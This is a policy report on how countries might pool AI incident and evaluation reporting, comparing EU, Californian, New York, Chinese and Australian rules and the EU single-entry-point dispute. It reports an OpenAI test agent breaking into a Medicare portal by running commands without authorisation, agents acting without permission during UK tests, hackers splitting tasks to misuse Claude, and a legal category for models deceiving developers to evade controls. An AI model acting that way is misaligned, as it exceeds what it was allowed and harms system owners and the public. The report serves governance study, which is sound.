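# Shared secretariats and pooled reporting for AI incidents and evaluations across countries

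## Who must report AI incidents and evaluations today, and what could be pooled

Governments have begun to require companies that build AI to send them incident reports and evaluation reports. An incident report describes harm, near-harm or loss of control involving an AI system, and a company or anyone else can send one to an authority or a database. An evaluation report records tests of a model's abilities, risks or safeguards, run by the developer, a government institute or an outside firm. A developer that sells in many countries can have to send much the same report to several governments, on different forms and by different deadlines.

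Pooled reporting is any arrangement that lets one filing, one form or one store of reports serve several authorities. Opinion divides into roughly three camps. The first wants a single international body to hold the reports and control who may see them, run by a secretariat (the permanent staff that serves a treaty or an international organisation). The second wants reports to go only to national authorities, each under its own law. The third takes a middle position and wants a common form that several governments would accept, with each still receiving reports itself. Governments have little experience with any of these arrangements for AI, so most of the evidence comes from chemicals, nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, where they have shared secretariats, databases or tests for decades.

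### The Medicare breach

Between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI staff had set this one to research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the portal's server run instructions through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare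 breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Ministers called the impact minor. They also named three other government sites the agent had visited. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described its behaviour on those sites as "entirely normal".

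OpenAI did not notice the breach for almost eight weeks. Its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company wrote to Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42am on 10 September. Some dates in earlier press accounts differ by a day. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 18 June for the breach, 11 August for the discovery and 84 days for the total delay. Time zones probably explain the difference, since it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. Measured in one time zone, the delay from breach to notice was just under 83 days. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

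OpenAI's notice went to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff found it about 36 hours later, in a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI was slow, but the Australian government caused part of the delay.

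OpenAI appears to have had no duty to notify the authorities. According to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that notification was at their own discretion and that they would accept a law on the matter. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply". Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) cites the Australian broadcaster ABC's reading that OpenAI probably committed no crime under Australia's computer intrusion laws. The federal police did not investigate, and told the inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

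On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Albanese presented this as mandatory reporting, but Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that officials should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no deadline or start date. The government plans to put a bill before parliament in 2027 and to set up a regulator with power to impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies would also have to open their models to independent evaluation. Those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, and Albanese said that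 national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies should notify. The government is also weighing a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that ministers only ever consider the toughest measures, rather than adopting them.

### The laws that require reports

If the agent had entered a government portal in Lisbon, OpenAI might have had to report it, though probably not under Article 73, the main reporting rule in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI probably would not have had to report it if the portal had been in Sacramento. These outcomes depend on how each law defines an incident.

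Article 73 applies only to providers, meaning the firms that put a system on the market, and only for "high-risk" AI. This legal class includes uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, along with safety components of products such as medical devices. *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident or the reasonable likelihood of one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the outer limits as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. All of these are harms that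 have already happened. An agent that reads internal file names does not easily fit any of them, and a research agent is not a high-risk system.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not formally change the date on which Article 73 starts to apply. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the amendments in June, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* accordingly lists the serious-incident duties as in force from 2 August 2026.

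Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those rules apply, the structure of the Act suggests that no system legally counts as high-risk, so no provider has to report under Article 73, though a regulator might argue otherwise. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date may stay outside the Act for longer, because it covers them only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

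*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines for the rule because they assume one system, one failure and one cause. Its example is a cyberattack in which state-linked hackers split the work into innocuous-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude, so that no single step would clearly have been reportable. The paper also found no structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to file a report.

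The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. It covers providers wherever they are headquartered. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with "systemic risk" (presumed if training took more than 10^25 computing operations) must evaluate the model and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The five-day limit is the closest any existing rule comes to a deadline for what happened at Services Australia, though a developer could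 dispute whether it covers an internal test of an unreleased model. Companies seem unsure which incidents they must report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI had filed by early September, although it was not clearly required to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a different trigger. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;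 and a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The last requires no actual harm, which sets California apart from the EU. But on the public facts, the OpenAI agent got round Services Australia's controls, not OpenAI's, and injured nobody.

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and also counted certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights, that showed an increased risk of such harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour limit for reporting. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will face the same definition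 in both states but different deadlines. Members of Congress have introduced a bill on reporting dangerous AI behaviour, but there is no general federal duty to report.

China's reporting duties come largely from cybersecurity and content rules. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain grade within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than Western ones, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents whether or not AI is involved. Model misbehavior that doesn't breach a network may not be covered.

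| Where | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Death, serious harm to health, property or environment, lasting infrastructure disruption, breach of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days | Member state's authority; AI Office for some systems | In force since August 2026; high-risk rules start December 2027 |
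| EU, systemic-risk models (Article 55) | Serious incidents involving the model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (an appropriate authority if danger is imminent) | In force |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State government | Takes effect January 2027 |
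| China | Cybersecurity incident above a set grade | 1 or 4 hours for most companies | Cyberspace and sector authorities | In force; not specific to AI |
| Australia | None yet | None yet | None yet | Bill due in 2027 |

All the AI-specific deadlines run from when the developer knows or determines that something has happened. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have brought OpenAI's notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI did not know about the incident.

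Most other countries require little reporting of AI incidents and evaluations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Reporting duties mostly used channels that governments had built for other purposes, so they fell more on deployers, platforms and supervised firms than on the companies that train the models. The World Internet Conference, a China-based body, similarly found in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents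 and sharing near misses. Both are desk studies of public documents, so they may count duties that go unused in practice.

Even fewer laws require evaluation reports. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that obliges model developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public evaluation body they found lacked power to act on its results. Their sample left out China and the United States, which has only state laws on this. In California, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. In China, providers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. These records differ a good deal, and a European model report would not contain the information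 required for a Chinese registration.

Incident and evaluation records can also overlap. The Medicare breach happened during an evaluation, and OpenAI found it by reviewing its evaluation and training logs. The designers of a pooled system would have to decide whether such an event belongs in the incident database, the evaluation database, or both.

### Five functions that can be pooled separately

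The work that follows a report divides into five functions: administration, intake, storage, analysis and judgment. Governments could share any one of them and keep the rest, so "sharing a secretariat" can mean several different things, which arguments about it often confuse.

Administration means calling meetings, keeping the forms up to date, translating documents and paying staff. It is the least sensitive function to hand over because it involves no access to what a developer has written.

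Intake means receiving reports, checking that they are complete and passing them to the right people. The Medicare case was partly an intake failure: a serious notice went to a mailbox for bug reports from outsiders, then took more than a week to reach the top of government. A shared intake desk with a round-the-clock duty officer might have cut that to hours, provided the desk had known whom to call in Canberra. Intake also has to reach people other than developers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases.

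Countries that pool reports would need to decide who stores the files, whose law applies and who keeps them secure. Public databases of AI incidents already exist, though they have no legal force. The AI Incident Database collects accounts that volunteers submit, mostly from the press, and it logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. A shared store of confidential filings would hold more sensitive material, since the most useful parts of a report may also show an attacker how to cause the same incident again.

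Analysis here means comparing reports, finding patterns and working out causes. The number of reports matters most at this stage, because a single country may see one odd case where twenty countries together would see a trend. Without a shared definition of an incident, however, a pooled database might count the same fault in one model across six countries as one incident or six, a problem that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsettled. They distinguish legal definitions, which must eventually agree because they set each party's obligations, from classification schemes, several of which can coexist in one database for different purposes. Countries could therefore share analysis before agreeing on categories, as long as their reports contained the same basic facts, which the OECD's common reporting framework is meant to supply.

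Judgment is deciding whether a developer broke a rule and what should follow. Governments guard this function most closely, and a country can keep it while sharing the other four.

The EU shows how far pooling can go inside one legal order. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has had sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions where a sector has its own supervisor. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also receive serious incident reports that would otherwise go to national authorities. For these systems, twenty-seven countries have, in effect, pooled intake, storage, analysis and judgment in one office. They could do this because a common parliament makes their law and a common court can overrule the AI Office.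 A secretariat shared by Australia, Japan and the United States would have no such parliament or court.

### What national accountability consists of

National accountability means that a developer answers to a country's authority, which answers to that country's courts, legislature and public. To judge whether pooling would weaken this accountability, it helps to consider four things the authority can do: get the full report without anyone's permission, ask the developer follow-up questions, reach and publish its own conclusion, and impose penalties. The authority must also answer at home when it fails to impose them.

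In September 2026, Australia was weak on most of these without any pooling. OpenAI chose what to tell the government in an email. The company also offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and a senior executive answered questions before a parliamentary inquiry, but ministers had no AI-specific law to compel any of this. They were free to reach their own conclusion, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. They then published their review's recommendations but withheld its findings. Nobody imposed a penalty. For a country like Australia, the relevant comparison is therefore between a pooled system and the control it has now, which is much less than full control.

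The four abilities also depend on different functions. Sharing administration affects none of them. Shared intake and storage threaten access if the custodian may withhold a file or must ask the developer before releasing it, but not if every report goes to every entitled authority on arrival. Shared analysis can weaken the third ability, because an authority that receives only the custodian's summary has little to check it against. If a shared body takes over judgment, it also takes over penalties, though national authorities may keep a role, as they do in the EU. Under the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a national authority that wants action on a system under the AI Office's supervision sends a request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers or why it will not. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the office can fine the company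 and add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The national authority gives up the decision but gains a right to an answer and an enforcer that can impose larger penalties than most national regulators could alone.

Answering at home, the second half of the fourth ability, is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve the developer. In November, Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence on the Medicare breach, and a minister had to table it. That is how Australians found out about the unread email and the nine days. A custodian in another country would have no duty to answer her unless the agreement that created it imposed one.

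## The case for one international custodian

Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models, but people in nearly every country use them. Supporters of an international custodian, a single body to hold the reports, therefore want reporting to cover every country where the models are used. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, who directs a research group at Oxford University, argued for an international regime covering AI developers and the firms that supply their computing power. He expected it to "enable detection of attempts to avoid domestic regulation" (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024). *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, including Trager, 2024) found strong benefits from handling incident monitoring and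 model evaluations internationally, but concluded that not every AI problem needs this, since cooperation between states is complex and costly.

### Seeing the whole pattern

- The same failure can turn up in several companies' models, and one model can do harm in several countries.
- Each authority receives only the reports its own law requires, and each company reports only on its own systems.
- Therefore only a body that receives all the reports can be sure of seeing the pattern.

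In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two developers each published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Together, the three accounts suggest a shared weakness in the agents or in how they are tested, whereas any one account could be attributed to a single organisation's carelessness. Outsiders could compare the accounts only because all three organisations published them.

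The best evidence for this argument comes from the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. Across twenty jurisdictions they found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report serious incidents. Each covers one actor's reports on what it controls: a developer on its model, a platform on its service, a public body on itself. None requires anyone to combine reports across companies or compare them across models, and no instrument creates "a body whose function is to hold the composite picture". The closest was a provision for a supervisor to keep an overview of the AI that its licensed firms develop and use, which covers one sector and relies on voluntary reports. The study leaves out the United States, China and all defence and national security rules, so a body with this job could exist there.

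The gap appears in California's law too. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Two of the researchers also worked on the twenty-jurisdiction study, so the findings are not fully independent. They propose eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination, those that warrant an alert or support, and those that need no international response. A developer's loss of control over a model would trigger coordination even if nobody had confirmed any harm. The Medicare breach, which no law clearly required OpenAI to report, might have qualified.

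### One filing instead of several

- One event can leave a developer owing reports to several authorities.
- A custodian could accept one filing and pass it to every authority entitled to it.
- Therefore the developer could report once, and its staff could spend the time saved on the incident itself.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a broader version of this point, that countries could reduce "institutional barriers and compliance costs" by recognising each other's standards. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the programme that produced it. Finance offers a precedent, as EU supervisors have studied a single hub for reports of serious technology failures. The saving would probably matter most when an incident crosses several borders and the company has to work out whom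 to tell while still investigating.

### Evidence for countries that cannot test

- Models reach countries whose governments have no means of testing them.
- Developers and a few government institutes hold most of the evaluation reports.
- Therefore a custodian with worldwide membership could give the other governments evidence they cannot produce.

Nine of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no evaluation body of any kind. Even the UK institute, among the best equipped, tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Governments want help with this. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while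 most others put safety first. The World Internet Conference proposes shared testing platforms, benchmark datasets and risk-assessment tools for national regulators that lack their own.

### Neutral ground between rivals

- Governments are reluctant to send sensitive reports to a rival, or to believe a rival's tests.
- An international body answers to all its members and belongs to none of them.
- Therefore rivals might share through it what they would never send each other.

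The World Internet Conference describes a widening "trust deficit" between states that has restricted the flow of information and weakened their ability to assess risks together. One of its models is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges governments to report at once any accident that may spread radiation to other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in September 1986. The comparison is imperfect because Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, whereas no comparable monitoring system would expose a government that hid an AI incident.

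### Who could hold the reports

Supporters have more often proposed parts of an international custodian than a whole one. The Future Society, a non-profit, comes close to a full proposal. In December 2025 it gathered 36 experts from twelve countries in London, including officials, company staff and people from national AI institutes. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists recommendations that won notable support there, though not consensus. One is that multilateral institutions should "develop or encourage shared incident repositories", and another calls for secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. The document leaves open who would run the repositories and whether companies would have to file with them.

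The OECD, whose members are mostly high-income democracies, already runs something like a world register of AI incidents. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches reputable news sources for reports of harm involving AI, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, so it misses incidents that companies don't disclose. The Medicare breach could hardly have appeared there before Albanese announced it, more than three months after it happened. The monitor's totals also depend on how it collects cases. Using its data, the World Internet Conference reports a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, while the AI Incident Database lists 233 for 2024.

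The OECD cannot compel a company or a government to report an AI incident, so any obligation would have to come from national law. It has published a common reporting framework, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a way to support both mandatory and voluntary reporting through its incident monitor. Neither China nor India is an OECD member, although the OECD's Global Partnership on AI includes some non-members. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) gives the OECD a more modest role, in which its AI Policy Observatory, or a UN coordinating board, would regularly review whether existing bodies conflict or leave gaps. Governments would then decide whether to centralise further.

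A UN body would have the widest membership, with 193 states. The World Internet Conference wants the General Assembly to mandate a platform, built on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, that has some power to oversee how states carry out their commitments. International conventions would gradually add binding obligations. The plan would also require companies and research institutes to share risk information when they develop models, allocate computing power and use data. That is closer to compulsory reporting than anything The Future Society proposes, but the plan does not specify who would store confidential filings or who could read them.

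The UN has no such powers over AI today. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the Geneva meeting. The session in New York in May 2027 is the last under the current mandate. The UN's scientific panel on AI might be a model for a custodian that analyses reports and leaves judgment to governments. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

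Governments could also create an agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four possible institutions, including an Advanced AI Governance Agency that would help make and enforce rules. It lists persuading states to join as one of the agency's main difficulties. China has gone furthest in practice. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, have signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue saw the organization as more about optics than clear commitments.

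American company leaders have their own version. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "an international forum for discussion that establishes globally accepted standards for testing", as Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports. The forum would also analyse models' abilities and risks. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) adds that the United States might lead it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the heads of those two companies asked for a US-led coalition on rules and standards, but the meeting produced no binding commitments. Tom Wheeler, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), urged leaders to accept the companies' idea if governments and civil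 society helped to set the standards. A forum of this kind would set and interpret tests, but Altman's description does not include receiving incident reports.

The last candidate is a joint secretariat of national AI institutes, somewhat like the one that several chemicals treaties share. The institutes already have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At its launch in November 2024, it included the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The Future Society wants the network to help develop reporting standards and common protocols for sharing information, with each institute keeping its independence. This group has the most technical skill of the four candidates, but its members outside the EU have very little legal power, and a secretariat could not demand reports that its members have no right to demand.

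### Objections and replies

Countries may not need a world body to see patterns in AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues, whose finding is the strongest support for a single custodian, also conclude that governments can close the gap individually, before any agreement exists. Only a few companies build the strongest models, so a regulator that received reports from all of them could see much of what a custodian would see. The European AI Office is already close to that position. Supporters of a custodian can reply that the Office would still miss much of what hospitals, banks and users notice outside the EU, and that other governments would learn only what it chose to share. This reply is convincing for harm that appears after release, but weaker for failures that developers find in their own logs, as OpenAI did, because one strict law could require developers to report those. Either way, a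 custodian could combine only what someone reports, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample.

One international custodian would replace few duplicate filings today, which weakens the argument that it would reduce paperwork. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for providers to report serious AI incidents. Even with California and, from January, New York, a developer has few AI-specific regulators to satisfy. Schwab and colleagues also cite the analyst Christoph's argument that firms can cheaply vary their documents from country to country because the expensive part, the model, stays the same. Supporters can answer with Christoph's warning that firms' stopgap compliance systems become separate national ones that are costly to merge later. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have AI bills with reporting duties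 before their legislatures, and Australia plans one. The savings from a single filing depend heavily on how many of these pass.

Evaluation reports are of little use to a government that cannot interpret or act on them. The Future Society notes that transparency rules assume regulators have the expertise and legal authority to do so, and that these assumptions rarely hold. Sharing can also leave the stronger partner in charge of the agenda and the methods, a risk that Schwab and colleagues raise about arrangements with the EU's AI Office. Supporters answer that an international body could pay for training and have its staff explain the results. Smaller states would also have a say in its methods, which they might not get in a deal with one large partner. A harder problem is that institutes obtain many of their results through voluntary agreements with developers, who could withdraw access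 if they expected the reports to be shared with dozens of governments.

Rivals may distrust an international body for the same reasons they distrust each other, and the proposals support this view. The World Internet Conference is based in China, Chinese organisations supplied many of its contributors, and its proposal attributes mistrust largely to export controls and "technological blockades". The American executives imagined a US-led forum or coalition. Chatham House researchers, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, think meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only by building on existing institutions.

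Supporters reply that governments could begin with narrow subjects. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe suggested starting with responses to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reporting of systemic risks in finance. Supporters also say governments could agree on the design in advance, so that it is ready if a crisis comes. Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl.

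## The case for reporting only to national authorities

National reporting is the default when countries have no other agreement, so governments seldom have to argue for it. In 2026 several European governments did, after the European Commission proposed a single EU portal for reports of cyberattacks and data leaks. The dispute produced an unusually full case for sending reports only to national authorities. Because the dispute concerns cybersecurity, and the proposed portal would not take reports under the AI Act, some of the arguments apply to AI much better than others.

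### The portal the Commission proposed

A company in the EU that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it under several laws at once. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if personal data leaked, and DORA applies to banks and other financial firms. NIS2 alone requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a full report within a month, according to CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national internet domain registries.

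On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "single-entry point" for these reports. The bill that contains it, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, would also change rules on personal data and cookies. The bill is still under negotiation, although the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which belong to the same package, are already in force.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal. Firms would file their reports there, and the portal would check the format and forward each report to the national bodies named in law. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the events that trigger a NIS2 report, its required content and its deadlines would stay the same. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* adds that ENISA would build on the reporting platform for the Cyber Resilience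 Act, a law on the security of digital products. Firms could retrieve their earlier filings, and they would need another way to report if the portal went down.

The Commission therefore wanted to pool the intake of reports and leave judgment to national authorities. The plan met strong resistance, even though an international custodian would take over far more.

### Why six governments opposed it

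On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections in a non-paper, an informal, non-binding statement of position (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026). Together the six could block a bill in the Council, where the member states' governments vote on EU laws. Blocking one takes at least four countries with over 35% of the EU's population, and the six have nearly two-thirds.

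The six first argue that national teams have earned firms' trust over years. Each member state has a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, which a firm can call when it is under attack. The people who receive the report can also help the firm recover, so reporting is a way to get help as well as a legal duty. The six add that small and medium-sized firms, which are the most vulnerable to attack, have already done the work of adapting to national reporting. Sending reports to the EU instead could weaken firms' relationship with their national teams and delay the response.

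They also argue that most firms operate in one member state or only a few, and that a central portal would complicate reporting for these firms to help a minority that may not gain much either. CENTR points out that EU cybersecurity and data protection laws mostly place a firm under the authority of the country where it is established, so even a company with customers across Europe usually reports to one government. The main exceptions are some telecoms providers and companies from outside the EU, which may have to report in several countries. CENTR concludes that the portal would mostly help a limited number of foreign companies.

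The six also warn that a successful attack on a central store of cyber incident reports would be a risk to national security. The store would hold reports from 27 countries describing how attackers got in and what remains exposed. An ordinary breakdown could also stop reporting across the whole EU.

Finally, they appeal to national competence, the powers that EU countries have not transferred to the EU. Some reporting duties come from national law and would continue alongside the European ones, so a firm might have to use both the EU portal and a national system. The six want member states to remain "the sole and direct recipient of all notifications".

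They proposed that ENISA run a public website listing who must report what, where and by when, with links to the national forms. It would store no reports, and visitors could use it anonymously. Governments would then align their deadlines, templates and definitions, agree on a common set of data for firms to submit, and merge their own reporting points where feasible. They saw little sense in a shared reporting portal until this work is done.

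The paper supports parts of its case with neither figures for how many firms report in several countries nor evidence that firms would trust their national team less if a report reached it through ENISA. These governments also run the teams whose role is in question. But the point about the order of work is hard to dispute, because forwarding a form does not reconcile the laws behind it.

### A portal that stores nothing

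The Commission had answered much of this three weeks before the six wrote their paper. Its slides for national officials, dated 13 February and reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), followed a technical workshop with more than 150 participants from the member states. They describe the portal as merely "a tool/conduit" that ENISA could run without any central store of data. Countries could connect their own reporting platforms to it, so that firms kept using a system they knew. National authorities would still assign case numbers, offer help and talk to the firm directly.

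If ENISA keeps no reports, an attacker has much less to steal there, but filings would still pass through one system, and firms would have to use other channels when it failed. The Commission had no real answer to the objection that few firms operate across borders, except that firms with a good national platform would notice little change.

Luxembourg supported the portal on conditions but raised a harder problem. Its comments appear in a second Council of the EU document, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), dated 11 March, which collects written comments from the member states. Luxembourg's financial regulator asked how EU supervisors and other affected countries would see a report if the only copy stayed in Luxembourg. If ENISA fetched the data for them, it would end up with a database of Luxembourg's incidents after all. The country's general regulator for NIS2, which has run a national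 reporting platform, asked what would happen when a report went to the wrong authority.

The financial regulator's question points to a weakness in the Commission's defence. The best reason for pooling reports is the chance to see patterns across countries, and a portal that keeps nothing cannot compare reports. This design makes the Commission's proposal safer but loses most of the benefit of pooling.

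Countries can have incidents reported to their own authorities and still analyse them together. Under DORA, financial firms report serious technology failures to their national authority, and Luxembourg's regulator already passes such reports on to the EU's financial supervisors automatically. In June 2026 those supervisors published an analysis of the major incidents of 2025. System failures or malfunctions caused half of them, and almost a third started at outside technology suppliers, according to CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2026). A single national authority could easily miss a supplier's part in such failures, since the same supplier may serve banks in many countries. Supporters of national reporting can cite this as evidence that countries can see the larger pattern while still receiving reports first. But they would miss the pattern if each national authority kept its reports to itself.

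### The Council's position and the unfinished talks

By June the Council was moving away from the Commission's plan. Cyprus, then chairing its meetings, proposed creating an ENISA information point and letting each country decide whether to set up a national entry point, as long as these systems could work together. Pisonero, in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, reports that more than a dozen governments supported this, including Germany, France, Spain, Sweden and Luxembourg. Estonia suggested that countries develop common open-source software. A deal on the whole bill was due at the end of the month, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*.

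The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Each member state would have a national entry point for reports under different EU laws, and the EU would run an information point, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The plan includes "specific provisions towards a harmonised framework for incident notification" and for cross-border incidents, as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It keeps the national recipients that the six had demanded, but goes further than their paper, which proposed only a website and encouraged countries to merge their reporting points where feasible. The Council would also cut the number of reports. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says firms would have to report a leak of personal data only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so.

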